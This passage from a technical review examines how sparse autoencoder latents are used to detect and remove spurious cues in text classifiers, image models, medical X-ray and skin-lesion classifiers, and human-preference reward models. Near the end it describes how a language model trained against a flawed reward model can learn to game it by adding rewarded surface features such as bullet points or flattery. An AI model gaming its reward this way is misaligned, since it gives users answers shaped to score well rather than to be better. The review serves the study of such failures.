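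Bal's abstract gives a figure of up to 77% for inert features, but that figure comes from an earlier run and counts every attempted match in a poor SAE, including those below 0.90. There is little evidence from real models so far. In GPT-2, a small language model, only 7 of 83 concepts had a matching latent even at a looser threshold of 0.5, and one of those seven latents was never active when its concept was present. The concept directions were also differences of means, so they have the weakness described above.

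Before ablating a latent, researchers can count how often it is active on inputs that contain the cue, which takes little computation. If it is never active on those inputs, ablating it can't reveal whether the model uses the cue, and the next step should be to edit the cue in the input itself.

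## What happens when the suspected features are removed?

If ablation confirms that a feature carries a shortcut, researchers can remove the feature permanently to try to repair the model. How the model then performs is further evidence about the feature. For example, removing a latent for water should help a bird classifier recognize waterbirds on land and do little harm elsewhere.

Worst-group accuracy alone can make a repair look better than it is. In a task with two classes, guessing at random gets about 50% on every group, so a method that only damages a badly biased classifier could raise its worst-group accuracy from 25% to about 50%. A real repair also has to preserve average accuracy, and removing other features shouldn't produce the same gain.

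### SHIFT

Marks, Rager and colleagues introduced SHIFT, the best-known test of removal, in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025). They used only the professors and nurses from Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies. In the training set, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma 2 2B. Since gender predicted profession perfectly in the training set, the classifier could fit the labels equally well using either one.

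SHIFT first ranks SAE latents from all over the network by how much zeroing each would change the classifier's loss $m$. Rerunning the network for every latent would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimate the change from gradients. For a latent with activation $a$, they average the gradient over ten points between zero and $a$:

$$m(0) - m(a) \;\approx\; -\,a \cdot \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=0}^{9} \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{\,0.1\,i\,a}.$$

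In Pythia, 67 latents had large enough effects, and in Gemma, 46 did. Marks and colleagues looked up each one on Neuronpedia, which shows the passages that activate a latent most and the words it makes the model more likely to produce. They judged 55 of the Pythia latents and 43 of the Gemma latents irrelevant to profession, such as one that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. They set these to zero. As an optional last step, they refitted the linear classifier on the same biased training set, using activations from the ablated network.

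The table gives accuracy on the balanced test set. The "gender" columns show how often the prediction matches the person's gender if "professor" counts as male and "nurse" as female, so a classifier that ignores gender should score about 50% in those columns.

| Classifier | Profession, Pythia | Profession, Gemma | Gender, Pythia | Gender, Gemma | Worst group, Pythia | Worst group, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
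| Original | 61.9% | 67.7% | 87.4% | 81.9% | 24.4% | 18.2% |
| Random latents removed | 61.8% | 67.3% | 87.5% | 82.3% | 24.4% | 18.0% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% | 51.5% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT, then refitted | 93.1% | 95.0% | 52.0% | 52.4% | 89.0% | 92.9% |
| Latents chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 80.8% | 54.3% | 53.7% | 62.9% | 56.7% |
| Neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 65.1% | 73.2% | 84.3% | 41.5% | 5.6% |
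| Concept bottleneck probe | 83.3% | 90.2% | 60.1% | 50.1% | 67.7% | 86.7% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 95.0% | 49.4% | 50.6% | 91.9% | 93.1% |

Removing the latents nearly eliminated both classifiers' dependence on gender. It also hurt the Gemma classifier, whose 50.0% accuracy on the worst group is no better than chance. Refitting repaired this and brought both classifiers close to the ones trained on balanced data. The training set was still biased, so refitting could have restored the dependence on gender, but presumably the ablated activations had too little gender information left.

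The random latents are a weak control. If they came from the whole dictionary, most were probably inactive on these biographies. Removing a random 55 of the 67 influential Pythia latents would have been a harder test. The fifth row is better evidence that Marks and colleagues picked the right latents. For that row, they chose the same number of latents by measuring their effect on gender predictions in labelled data. Human judgement, which didn't use those labels, did better on Pythia's worst group and somewhat worse on Gemma's. The same procedure worked much less well with neurons, because the neurons that mattered most for gender also helped to identify professions.

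The concept bottleneck probe, which needs no SAE, classifies a biography by how similar its activations are to a set of concept vectors. It beat SHIFT on Gemma before refitting but not after.

### A task that single words can solve

The main objection to this experiment is that the task is too easy. Gender in these biographies shows up mostly in single words such as "she", "his" and "Mr", so detecting those words is enough. Other researchers repeated the Pythia experiment and ablated only the ten relevant latents at the embedding layer, where the network has looked up each word but hasn't yet combined it with its neighbours. The classifier scored 85.6% overall and 72.3% on the worst group, almost as good as with all 55 latents removed. Ablating the other 45 instead gave 84% and 58.5%.

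Training a classifier on an early layer of Pythia, after deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the training biographies, worked about as well as SHIFT with refitting and didn't require an SAE. The classifier scored 93.7% overall and 89.2% on the worst group.

Someone who deletes gendered words must already suspect that the classifier relies on gender, whereas someone using SHIFT needn't. On this task, though, a list of the words that best separate the two classes would probably have revealed the problem too. The experiment is good evidence that people can recognise the latents behind a cue made of words, but much weaker evidence that they can do so for cues like tone or flattery, which nobody can remove by deleting particular words.

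### A benchmark built on SHIFT

In Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, the researchers turned SHIFT into an automatic test of SAEs, called *spurious correlation removal*. It starts with a biased classifier, zeroes the $N$ latents that seem most responsible for the bias, and measures accuracy $A$ on balanced data. The score is

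$$S = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{biased}}},$$

where $A_{\text{balanced}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. By this formula, the SHIFT ablation above would score $26.6 / 31.1 \approx 0.86$ on Pythia but only $8.3 / 27.3 \approx 0.30$ on Gemma, even though it removed the dependence on gender in both. A low score can therefore mean that the cue is still there, or that removing it damaged something else.

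To choose the latents, the test multiplies each latent's contribution to a probe by how much its average activation differs between examples with and without the concept:

$$I_m = (p \cdot v_m)\,\big(\bar z_m^{+} - \bar z_m^{-}\big),$$

where $p$ is the probe's weight vector. One version uses the biased classifier as the probe and replaces the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which rates from 0 to 4 how closely each latent relates to gender and to profession. Its agreement with human ratings was moderate, at 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A faster version has no judge, and uses a probe trained to detect the spurious cue itself.

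The faster version needs labels for the cue, so it tests whether an SAE represents a known cue with a few dedicated latents, but not whether anyone would have found the cue by reading latents. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included the test in *SAEBench*, a standard suite that they ran on more than 200 SAEs. They chose zeroing over steering because steering a few latents can change a model's behaviour even if the concept is spread over many, while zeroing removes the concept only if every latent that carries it is zeroed. They also acknowledge that methods without SAEs do better on several of the suite's tasks.

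Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, recommends against using this benchmark, despite having worked on SAEBench. Chanin trained four SAEs on Gemma 2 2B for 1.5 billion tokens. With the usual ten latents removed, two of them scored worse as training went on. The 2024 study found that scores rose on average, but its training runs lasted only about 200 million tokens.

Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with known features and compared each SAE's score with how closely its latents matched the true features. The rank correlation was 0.65 with ten latents removed, −0.15 with 100 and −0.64 with 500, so better SAEs tended to score lower when many latents were removed. Even with ten removed, a perfect SAE built from the true features ranked below 11 of the 35. One possible reason is that a perfect SAE has only one latent for the cue, so the test also removes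 nine others that the classifier may need. An SAE that spreads the cue over ten latents would lose less of what the classifier needs.

The score still measures how far a given ablation moved a given classifier towards an unbiased one, but using it to rank SAEs looks unreliable. *Aligned Training* used this benchmark to compare training methods, so neither its mixed result on Gemma nor its consistent gain on Pythia is strong evidence about which SAEs separate concepts better.

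### Muting latents or retraining the decision layer

For image models, Kirichenko and colleagues offer a strong alternative to removal that doesn't require inspecting features. They keep a trained network's deep features and fit a new decision layer on images balanced across the groups. This often works because the network has usually learned the core features too, as their experiment with birds on plain grey suggested. But every image in the balanced set needs labels for both the class and the cue, so someone must have thought of the cue beforehand.

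In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues use the same kind of labels to choose latents instead. They train an SAE on the deep features and correlate each latent's activation with the presence of the cue. Then they mute the 1% of latents with the highest correlations, rebuild the deep features from the rest, and pass the rebuilt features to the original decision layer.

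Besides Waterbirds, they used photographs of skin lesions in which coloured patches appear next to half of the benign lesions and only 0.5% of the malignant ones. The worst group is malignant lesions with a patch, which a model that relies on patches would classify as benign. The table gives worst-group accuracy with 25 or 200 labelled images from each of the four groups.

| Dataset and network | Original | Latents muted, 25 labels | Layer retrained, 25 labels | Latents muted, 200 labels | Layer retrained, 200 labels |
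|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 41.2% | 58.4% | 50.3% | 57.0% |
| Skin lesions, ResNet-50 | 33.5% | 74.9% | 20.6% | 74.8% | 73.0% |
| Skin lesions, AlexNet | 38.6% | 52.8% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

With few labels, muting did better than retraining in three of the four cases, probably because retraining has to set thousands of weights from 100 images, while muting only has to rank the latents. On skin lesions, retraining the ResNet-50's layer with 25 labels per group reduced performance on the worst group. With 200 labels, the two methods were about equal on the ResNet-50, and retraining did better on AlexNet, an older network. Each test group had only 100 images, so differences of a few points could be chance.

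Muting also worked when the labelled images came from a single class. When they showed only benign lesions, some with patches and some without, the ResNet-50 reached 74.3% on the worst group. This is useful in medicine, where malignant examples with the right combination of cues may be scarce.

It is less clear that Ahsan and colleagues muted the right latents. Accuracy rose sharply as they muted the first few, which suggests that their ranking put the important ones near the top. It then stayed level until they had muted more than 70%, so most latents hardly affect the result. They don't include a comparison with muting a random 1%, which would have helped.

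### Removal without labelled images

*Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju, 2026) introduces DIAL, a method for CLIP and similar models that is meant to work without any labels. The user supplies only the name of the cue, such as "water background". DIAL uses the model itself to sort the images by whether they match the name, then picks latents that are more active on the matching images and whose directions resemble the name's embedding.

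It then removes the whole subspace that the chosen directions span. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning that subspace, the rebuilt embedding $\hat h$ becomes

$$\hat h' = \hat h - \lambda\, Q Q^\top \hat h,$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much to remove. DIAL edits only images that look like probable victims of the cue, based on how far they lie from the average of their predicted class and on the predictions for similar images. A second version, DIAL+, doesn't need the cue's name. It looks for latents whose removal flips predictions, and keeps those that do so most often among the probable victims.

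| Dataset and model | Worst group, original | DIAL | DIAL+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smaller CLIP | 78.89% | 83.47% | 83.42% |
| CelebA, larger CLIP | 73.35% | 85.24% | 85.15% |
| Waterbirds, smaller CLIP | 41.37% | 52.82% | 42.26% |
| Waterbirds, larger CLIP | 31.93% | 68.69% | 69.18% |
| Skin lesions, BiomedCLIP | 42.21% | 68.42% | 65.45% |
| COVID-19 scans, BiomedCLIP | 44.83% | 48.28% | 48.28% |

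DIAL+ is more interesting than DIAL for finding unsuspected cues, and it usually did about as well. But on Waterbirds with the smaller model, it achieved almost nothing. DIAL did only slightly better than chance there, while a method that changes only the classes' text descriptions, without an SAE, reached 60.28%. Yalavarthi and colleagues suggest that "land background" and "water background" cover too many different scenes for a short name to pick out the right latents. The gain on COVID-19 scans may come from a single image, since the two percentages match 13 and 14 correct out of 29.

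Removing the subspace worked much better than simply zeroing the chosen latents. Unselected latents may carry part of the cue in similar directions, and the projection removes that part too. The risk is that it also removes any core feature that points the same way.

Removing a single feature per class can sometimes be enough to reduce a model's reliance on spurious correlations. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, the researchers identified the spurious feature for each of seven ImageNet classes by examining one image per class. Ablating these features raised the model's *Spurious ImageNet* score from 0.854 to 0.904. SpuFix, which analyses all the training images of a class, reached 0.917.

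Overall ImageNet accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%, but this is a weak check for damage. A drop of 0.1 points is about 50 of the 50,000 validation images, and the seven classes together have only 350 validation images. Accuracy on those seven classes would be more informative.

### When the cue and the core feature share directions

Removing a direction from the activations removes everything that lies along it. Suppose the cue has direction $u$ and the core feature has direction $v$, both of length 1, with a cosine similarity of $c$. Removing $u$ leaves $v - c\,u$ of the core feature. If the decision layer's weights point along $v$, the core feature's contribution to the score shrinks to

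$$v \cdot (v - c\,u) = 1 - c^2$$

of what it was. With $c = 0.3$ it keeps 91% of its contribution, and with $c = 0.9$ only 19%. Refitting the decision layer can scale up what is left, which may be why it helped SHIFT so much on Gemma, but it scales up the noise as well. Zeroing a latent that mixes the two, like the "beak" latent that was partly water, has the same drawback.

In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) looked for this kind of overlap in a ResNet-18 trained on images of skin lesions. They scored each neuron in the last layer before the decision layer by the share of its heat map that falls on the coloured patch. Some neurons responded almost only to the patch and some almost only to the lesion, but many switched between the two from image to image. Disconnecting the neurons that scored above 0.7 raised worst-group accuracy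 only from 37% to 40%.

They then pruned connections throughout the network to remove whatever encoded the patch. Accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch rose from 37% to 45%, but accuracy on malignant lesions without one fell from 57% to 49%. Those lesions have no patch to mislead the model, so the pruning probably removed information about malignancy too.

Retraining the decision layer of the same network worked much better. It raised worst-group accuracy from 37% to 71%, though average accuracy fell from 85% to 79%. Retraining set 80% of the layer's weights to zero, but the average patch score of the remaining neurons was 0.39, almost the same as the 0.40 before, so the gain evidently didn't come from avoiding the patch neurons.

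A cue has no effect on a linear layer's output when the layer's weight vector $w$ is perpendicular to the cue's direction $u$ ($w \cdot u = 0$). This can happen even if every neuron the layer uses responds to the patch, as long as the positive and negative contributions cancel. The cancellation may not be exact, however, and Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, concluded that models with retrained last layers remain susceptible to spurious correlations.

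### Penalising reliance during training

Retraining the decision layer requires examples in which the cue and the label disagree. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, Goodfire, 2026) tests a training set that has none. The researchers built a version of Waterbirds with 2,066 training birds, each on the background that matches its label, and trained DINOv2 on it.

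Their method leaves the background in the activations and penalises the model for using it. They paste 64 birds onto both backgrounds and take the average difference in activations, scaled to length 1, as the background direction $u$. The training loss then becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla s(h) \cdot u)^2\big],$$

where $\nabla s(h) \cdot u$ measures how fast the class score changes as the activation moves along the background direction. For a linear decision layer this is just $w \cdot u$, so the penalty pushes the weights towards the perpendicular position that makes the layer ignore the cue. Other versions of the penalty measure how much the score changes when an image gets another image's value along $u$, or when noise shifts that value.

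With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was 51.6%. It was between 93% and 97.7% with the penalties at the last layer, close to that of a network trained on balanced data, and between 85.9% and 93.8% with the penalties at a middle layer. The test images showed 256 new birds on both backgrounds, so a model that used only the background would have misclassified half of the images.

When Fel and colleagues froze DINOv2 and trained only the layers on top, deleting the background direction worked about as well as penalising its use, but only the penalty left the background readable in the activations. When they trained the whole network with the penalty at the last layer, the background stayed readable in only some versions. The most accurate versions removed it from the network's representations, as far as the probes could detect. A network trained against one fixed direction can learn to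 encode the cue along another, so Fel and colleagues recalculated the direction every 100 training steps.

The gain is large for a dataset whose labels can't distinguish the bird from its background, but it depended on information that those labels don't provide. Fel and colleagues already knew that the background was the problem, and their paired images show every bird on both the right and the wrong background. With class labels, those 128 images would be enough to try retraining the decision layer instead of removing features.

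## What has this kind of inspection found in medical image models?

Spurious correlations are hard to find in medical images because many of the cues are consequences of the disease. In a collapsed lung, or *pneumothorax*, air leaks into the space around the lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube clearly visible on an X-ray. A classifier that relies on the drain will do well on patients whom doctors have already diagnosed and treated, but badly on untreated patients, who are the ones it could help.

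*Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) used 4,758 chest X-rays, half of them with pneumothorax. Tubes appeared in 74% of the pneumothorax images and 11% of the others. Predicting pneumothorax whenever a tube is present would correctly classify 1,753 of the positive images and 2,113 of the negative ones, for an accuracy of 81%. Tubes were slightly more common with the smallest collapses (77%) than with the largest (71%), perhaps because the tubes had already begun to reduce the collapse, so larger collapses don't explain the pattern.

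In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues trained a classifier on 24,000 X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection. They tested it on 300 images with pneumothorax and 300 with neither pneumothorax nor a drain, and varied how many of the positive images had drains. The table gives the AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a random positive image above a random negative one.

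| Positive test images with a drain | AUC, CheXpert | AUC, images from another collection |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Half | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None | 0.767 | 0.655 |

Treated and untreated patients may differ in other ways, so this gap alone doesn't prove that the classifier uses the drain. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) has stronger evidence. Its classifiers gave pneumothorax a higher probability when a drain was present, even in patients without the disease. Drains also explained much of a known difference in performance between men and women. That difference was no longer significant when both groups had drains equally often. Measuring performance by sex would have revealed the difference, but not that drains contributed to it.

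### An audit of a chest X-ray classifier

Fel and colleagues' study of reliance penalties includes an audit that begins with reading latents and ends with repairing a classifier. They built a training set of 1,152 CheXpert X-rays, 576 with both pneumothorax and a drain and 576 with neither, so a classifier could fit the labels by detecting either the disease or its treatment. They trained a linear classifier on top of RAD-DINO, a frozen network pretrained on chest X-rays.

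One study trained an SAE with 12,288 latents on RAD-DINO's output for each image patch, and kept the 120 latents that best separated the two classes in the training images. This method ranks latents by how well they predict the label, not by how much they contribute to the classifier's score. In this training set, a latent for drains can predict the label as well as one for collapsed lungs, so telling them apart requires something other than this ranking.

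Fel and colleagues gave this task to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5. For each latent, the model received the five training X-rays with the strongest activations, with the active regions highlighted, and returned a short description and a score from 0 to 10. They ran the procedure with two prompts, one about tubes and one about spurious cues in general.

| | Tube prompt | General prompt |
|---|---|---|
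| Mentions that all pneumothorax cases have drains | Yes | No |
| Latents kept (score of 8 or more) | 24 | 38 |
| Examples | Chest drains in various positions | Drains, ECG leads, burned-in text, image borders |

Eighteen latents were on both lists.

The next step turned the flagged latents into labels for images. If $S$ is the set of flagged latents, each image gets the score

$$a(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{m \in S} \frac{z_m^{\max}(x) - \mu_m}{\sigma_m},$$

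where $z_m^{\max}(x)$ is the highest activation of latent $m$ on any patch, and $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m$ are that value's mean and standard deviation. Fel and colleagues scored 600 X-rays, half of them with pneumothorax. Within each half, they treated the top 40% as having the cue and the bottom 40% as lacking it, and discarded the rest. They then paired images from the top and bottom, which gave 240 pairs. Both images in a pair have the same diagnosis, so the differences between them should mostly reflect the cue.

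The average difference in activations gives only one direction, but drains can enter from either side and at various angles, so Fel and colleagues added the directions in which the pairs' differences varied most. Eight directions worked better than one. The resulting subspace contained almost all of the direction they had calculated from drain labels. The part of that direction inside the subspace had a length of 0.98 out of 1, compared with the roughly 0.1 that would be expected for a random subspace of the same size. They then trained the decision layer with a penalty for relying on any of the eight directions.

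Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on data balanced across drains and disease. Penalising the subspace matched or beat balanced training in several settings, with either prompt.

These figures are uncertain because the test set had only 100 patients, 25 for each combination of disease and drain. With 25 patients, an accuracy of 56% has a standard error of about 10 points, so the results can't show that the subspace is better than balanced data. The improvement over ordinary training is more likely to be real, but it amounts to about six patients. Even 56% is close to guessing, so we would also need the average accuracy to judge the repair.

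*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) handles cues that look different from image to image by sorting images by where the evidence for a shortcut lies, rather than by using a subspace. It does this because a heat map averaged over a whole dataset can hide a cue that occurs in only some images. The paper reports several distinct spatial patterns within single datasets, including CheXpert. The method needs labels for the suspected attribute, so it can locate a known shortcut but not discover a new one.

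### How much the prompt gave away

The general prompt gave the language model a lot of help, although Fel and colleagues call the audit autonomous. The prompt never mentions drains, but it names the disease and lists medical devices, image borders and burned-in text as possible spurious cues. All the examples in the right-hand column of the table fit one of these categories. The language model still had to recognise drains in the highlighted regions without labels, which is useful. But the experiment provides little evidence about whether the language model would flag a cue that the researchers had not anticipated.

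Fel and colleagues also used drain labels to balance the 600 X-rays, with 150 for each combination of disease and drain. In the original training set, every patient with pneumothorax had a drain, so pairing images within that class would have compared only images with drains. They also used drain labels to choose the number of directions and other settings, based on worst-group accuracy on a separate set of 100 patients. Someone who didn't suspect drains would not have had the balanced images or this validation score.

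An automatic detector produced the drain labels. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes a detector of this kind, trained on labels from Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues. Two data science students with no medical imaging experience had made those labels. The detector's AUC was 0.84 on 60 test images, and the researchers kept only its most confident predictions. If the labels in the Goodfire audit contain similar errors, a few patients in the "no drain" groups may have had drains. This matters because each group has only 25 patients.

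The audit also can't show whether the classifier relied on ECG leads or image borders, because the penalty covered all the flagged cues together. Ablating each cue's latents separately would help answer this.

### Ranking thousands of words

Multimodal models that answer medical questions in text have no decision layer with a score for each disease. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, therefore start from a list of words, such as the 20,000 most common in English plus medical terms. CLIP scores how well each word matches each image. For each word $k$, a linear regression predicts these scores from the multimodal model's activations, and its weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction $v_k$. The word's importance is

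$$\psi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla S(a_i)\cdot v_k,$$

the average rate at which the log-probability $S$ of an answer such as "malignant" changes as the activations $a_i$ move in that direction. Janizek and colleagues repeat this on resampled sets of images and keep the words whose importance differs reliably from zero. Ranking 20,000 words took about a minute and a half on one graphics card.

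A test of visual concept ranking used models trained on artificial images in which a cue was negatively correlated with the label, then audited them on images in which the correlation was positive. Visual concept ranking got the direction of the cue's effect right 92% of the time. Correlating the CLIP scores with the models' answers got it right only 18% of the time, because this picked up the correlation in the audit images. Visual concept ranking failed on concepts of position, such as left and right, so it might miss a model's reliance on where something is in a scan.

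When OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, a small open model, classified photographs of skin lesions, two of the leading concepts that raised the probability of "malignant" were "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (bleeding under the skin). The images that best matched these words showed the blue or purple ink that dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. Like the drain, the ink is there because a doctor has already noticed something.

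The ranking also led to a more specific prediction. Ink should affect the model's answers for patients with dark skin whether or not the prompt included example diagnoses, but for patients with light skin only when the prompt had no examples. Janizek and colleagues added purple dots to generated images of skin, and the model's answers changed as predicted. The model's weights were the same throughout, so the results of an audit with one prompt may not hold for the same model with another prompt.

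But the generated images contained no lesions, so the model may have treated the dots as lesions. Dots of another colour would have been a useful control. Confusion between dots and lesions doesn't easily explain why the effect disappeared for light skin when the prompt included examples. The lack of lesions also limits a second finding, that a related model gave lower probabilities of malignancy when the background was a face or scalp. Janizek and colleagues warn that these lower probabilities could lead to missed diagnoses, but they didn't test this with real lesions at those sites.

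They also used the second model to distinguish normal from abnormal chest X-rays, with 200 of each from CheXpert. One of the top concepts was "wiring", and the images that matched it best showed pacemaker wires, ECG leads and other devices. Janizek and colleagues call this an obvious shortcut, but they didn't edit any X-rays to confirm that the model used the devices. The cue also may not be spurious for this task, since many people would not call an X-ray with a pacemaker normal.

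### Testing correlated concepts together

In medical data, sex, income, scanner settings and disease are often correlated, so testing one concept at a time can flag many that the model doesn't use. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, test them jointly. The user supplies a set of images with labels for a list of concepts and for the outcome that the model predicts. The method then divides the variance of a layer's activations into shares that add up to 1:

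$$\sum_k I_k + I_{\text{outcome}} + \sigma^2 = 1,$$

where $I_k$ is the share of concept $k$ and $\sigma^2$ is the share that nothing on the list explains.

The method first finds combinations of concepts that vary most closely with combinations of activations. It then ranks the concepts in each combination by weight and adds them to a regression in that order. It credits each concept only with the variance that the earlier ones haven't explained.

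For example, suppose a model's output has a correlation of 0.8 with sex and 0.4 with income, and sex and income have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. Tested alone, income explains $0.4^2 = 16\%$ of the variance. But sex comes first and explains $0.8^2 = 64\%$, and it also accounts for all of income's correlation with the output, because $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. Income therefore gets a share of zero, and 36% of the variance remains unexplained.

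Rane and colleagues tested the method by pasting a microscope lens onto between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images in a skin cancer dataset and training a classifier on each version. Excluding the unexplained part of the final scores, the lens's share rose from about 0% to 43%. In a classifier trained without the lens, its share stayed below 1% even when the lens and melanoma had a correlation of 0.94 in the audit images. A linear probe gave the lens a share of up to 12%.

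Rane and colleagues then applied the method to a network that predicts binge drinking from brain scans of middle-aged and older people. The network was right 60.0% of the time, but this may reflect sex differences rather than an effect of drinking on the brain. Among 30 concepts, sex had by far the largest share in the final layer, and binge drinking explained almost nothing beyond it. When they retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. The original correlation was 0.23, so if both groups were the same size, predicting from sex alone would be right about 61.5% of the time, slightly more often than the original network.

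For a network that estimates age from brain scans, the method attributed 77% of the variance in the output to age and less than 1% to the other concepts. A linear probe ranked employment status and sex highest after age. Rane and colleagues checked whether the predictions depended on each suspected concept after accounting for age and the other suspected concepts. They found a dependence on the three concepts their method ranked highest after age, but not on employment status or sex.

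Including the outcome in the list reduces false alarms, but it could also hide a shortcut. If a cue and the disease are strongly correlated in the audit images, the disease may come first, and the method may attribute the cue's effect to it. On the Goodfire training set, where drains and pneumothorax always occur together, no method of this kind could separate them. For classifiers that did use the lens, Rane and colleagues ran the audit on images in which the lens's correlation with melanoma was only 0.30. Their tests with strong correlations involved only cues that the classifier hadn't learned, so they don't show how often the method would miss a real shortcut.

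The method also can't find concepts that aren't on the list. In the age network, 22% of the output variance remained unexplained, either because a concept was missing or because a concept's effect wasn't linear. An SAE could suggest missing concepts, and the joint test could then check whether they add anything to the known ones.

### Who decides whether a medical cue is spurious

Whether a medical cue is spurious depends on the model's purpose. A chest drain is a spurious cue for detecting a collapsed lung, but a core feature for a model that checks whether the drain is in the right place. Sex might be acceptable evidence in a model meant only to predict who drinks heavily, but not in one meant to find the effects of drinking on the brain.

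Other latents take more clinical knowledge to judge. Under the general prompt in the Goodfire audit, findings that "merely tend to co-occur" with pneumothorax count as spurious. A broken rib might fit this description, but it can puncture a lung, so a radiologist who sees one has good reason to look for pneumothorax. A language model's score for such a latent would be hard to trust without a clinician's opinion.

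Clinicians have so far had little part in naming latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on representations of about 910,000 CT and MRI images. For one of the networks, using just ten latents lowered the AUC on anatomical tasks from 0.907 to about 0.80. The latents therefore kept 87.8% of the AUC, but only roughly 73% of the advantage over guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5.

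A medical vision-language model described 100 latents from each of two networks. A second copy of the model then tried to pick the right description for each latent from five options, and succeeded for 70 latents in one network and 83 in the other. The descriptions included the type of scan, the imaging plane and the patient's demographics, any of which could become a shortcut if correlated with a diagnosis. The study couldn't test this because its dataset leaves out pathological cases. No clinician checked the descriptions, and Wesp and colleagues call expert evaluation a key next step.

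## Can the method find spurious cues in human preference data and reward models?

Developers train most chat models partly on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a *reward model* learns from these choices to give any answer a score. If $R(x, y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the usual assumption is that

$$P(y_A \text{ beats } y_B) = \sigma\big(R(x, y_A) - R(x, y_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

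so a lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains a language model to write answers that score highly.

A shortcut in a reward model can do more harm than one in an ordinary classifier, because a language model trained to score well can add whatever raises its score. A bird classifier that relies on water in the background can't change the photographs it receives. Suppose people prefer answers with bullet points because those answers tend to be better organised. If the reward model learns to reward the bullet points themselves, the language model will learn to use them everywhere.

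Deciding which cues are spurious is also harder, because the label records what somebody liked. A preference for flattery is real, but flattery is a spurious cue if the label is supposed to mean "better answer", as developers usually want it to.

### Regressing choices on differences between answers

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, follow much the same steps as HypotheSAEs, but with pairs of answers. An embedding model turns both answers into vectors, and they subtract one from the other. Most of what the answers share, such as their topic, cancels out. They then train an SAE on these differences, with only 32 latents, of which about four are active for each pair. (Encoding each answer separately and subtracting the latents would also work, but the dictionary would then have to cover everything the answers are about.)

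A language model describes each latent from five pairs in which it is strong. A second model uses the description to judge up to 300 other pairs, and Movva and colleagues discard the latent if these judgements don't correlate significantly with its activations. For each remaining latent $z_j$, they fit

$$P(y_A \text{ beats } y_B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell),$$

where $\ell$ is the difference in word count. People favour longer answers in many datasets, and without this term several latents would simply stand in for length. Each latent gets its own regression, so two latents that usually occur together can both get credit for the same preference. The elastic net has the opposite weakness, since it may drop one of them.

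The method ran on seven datasets, after a filter removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems. The table shows some of the results. Its third column is the average change in an answer's predicted chance of winning when the answer has the feature.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena (votes by users of a public website) | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
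| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 points | 45% |
| HH-RLHF (paid annotators) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 points | 9% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points | 13% |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 points | 10% |

A regression on all 32 latents predicted the choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. On average, the regression achieved 67% of the reward model's advantage over guessing. This is a lot for so few features, but it doesn't show that the reward model uses them. The remaining third of the advantage could also come partly from shortcuts.

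Some annotators in Community Alignment wrote down why they chose an answer. A language model judged that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's active latents, and 33.3% matched at least one of four random inactive ones. The difference is good evidence that the latents capture some of people's reasons, though the rate for inactive latents shows that the matching was loose.

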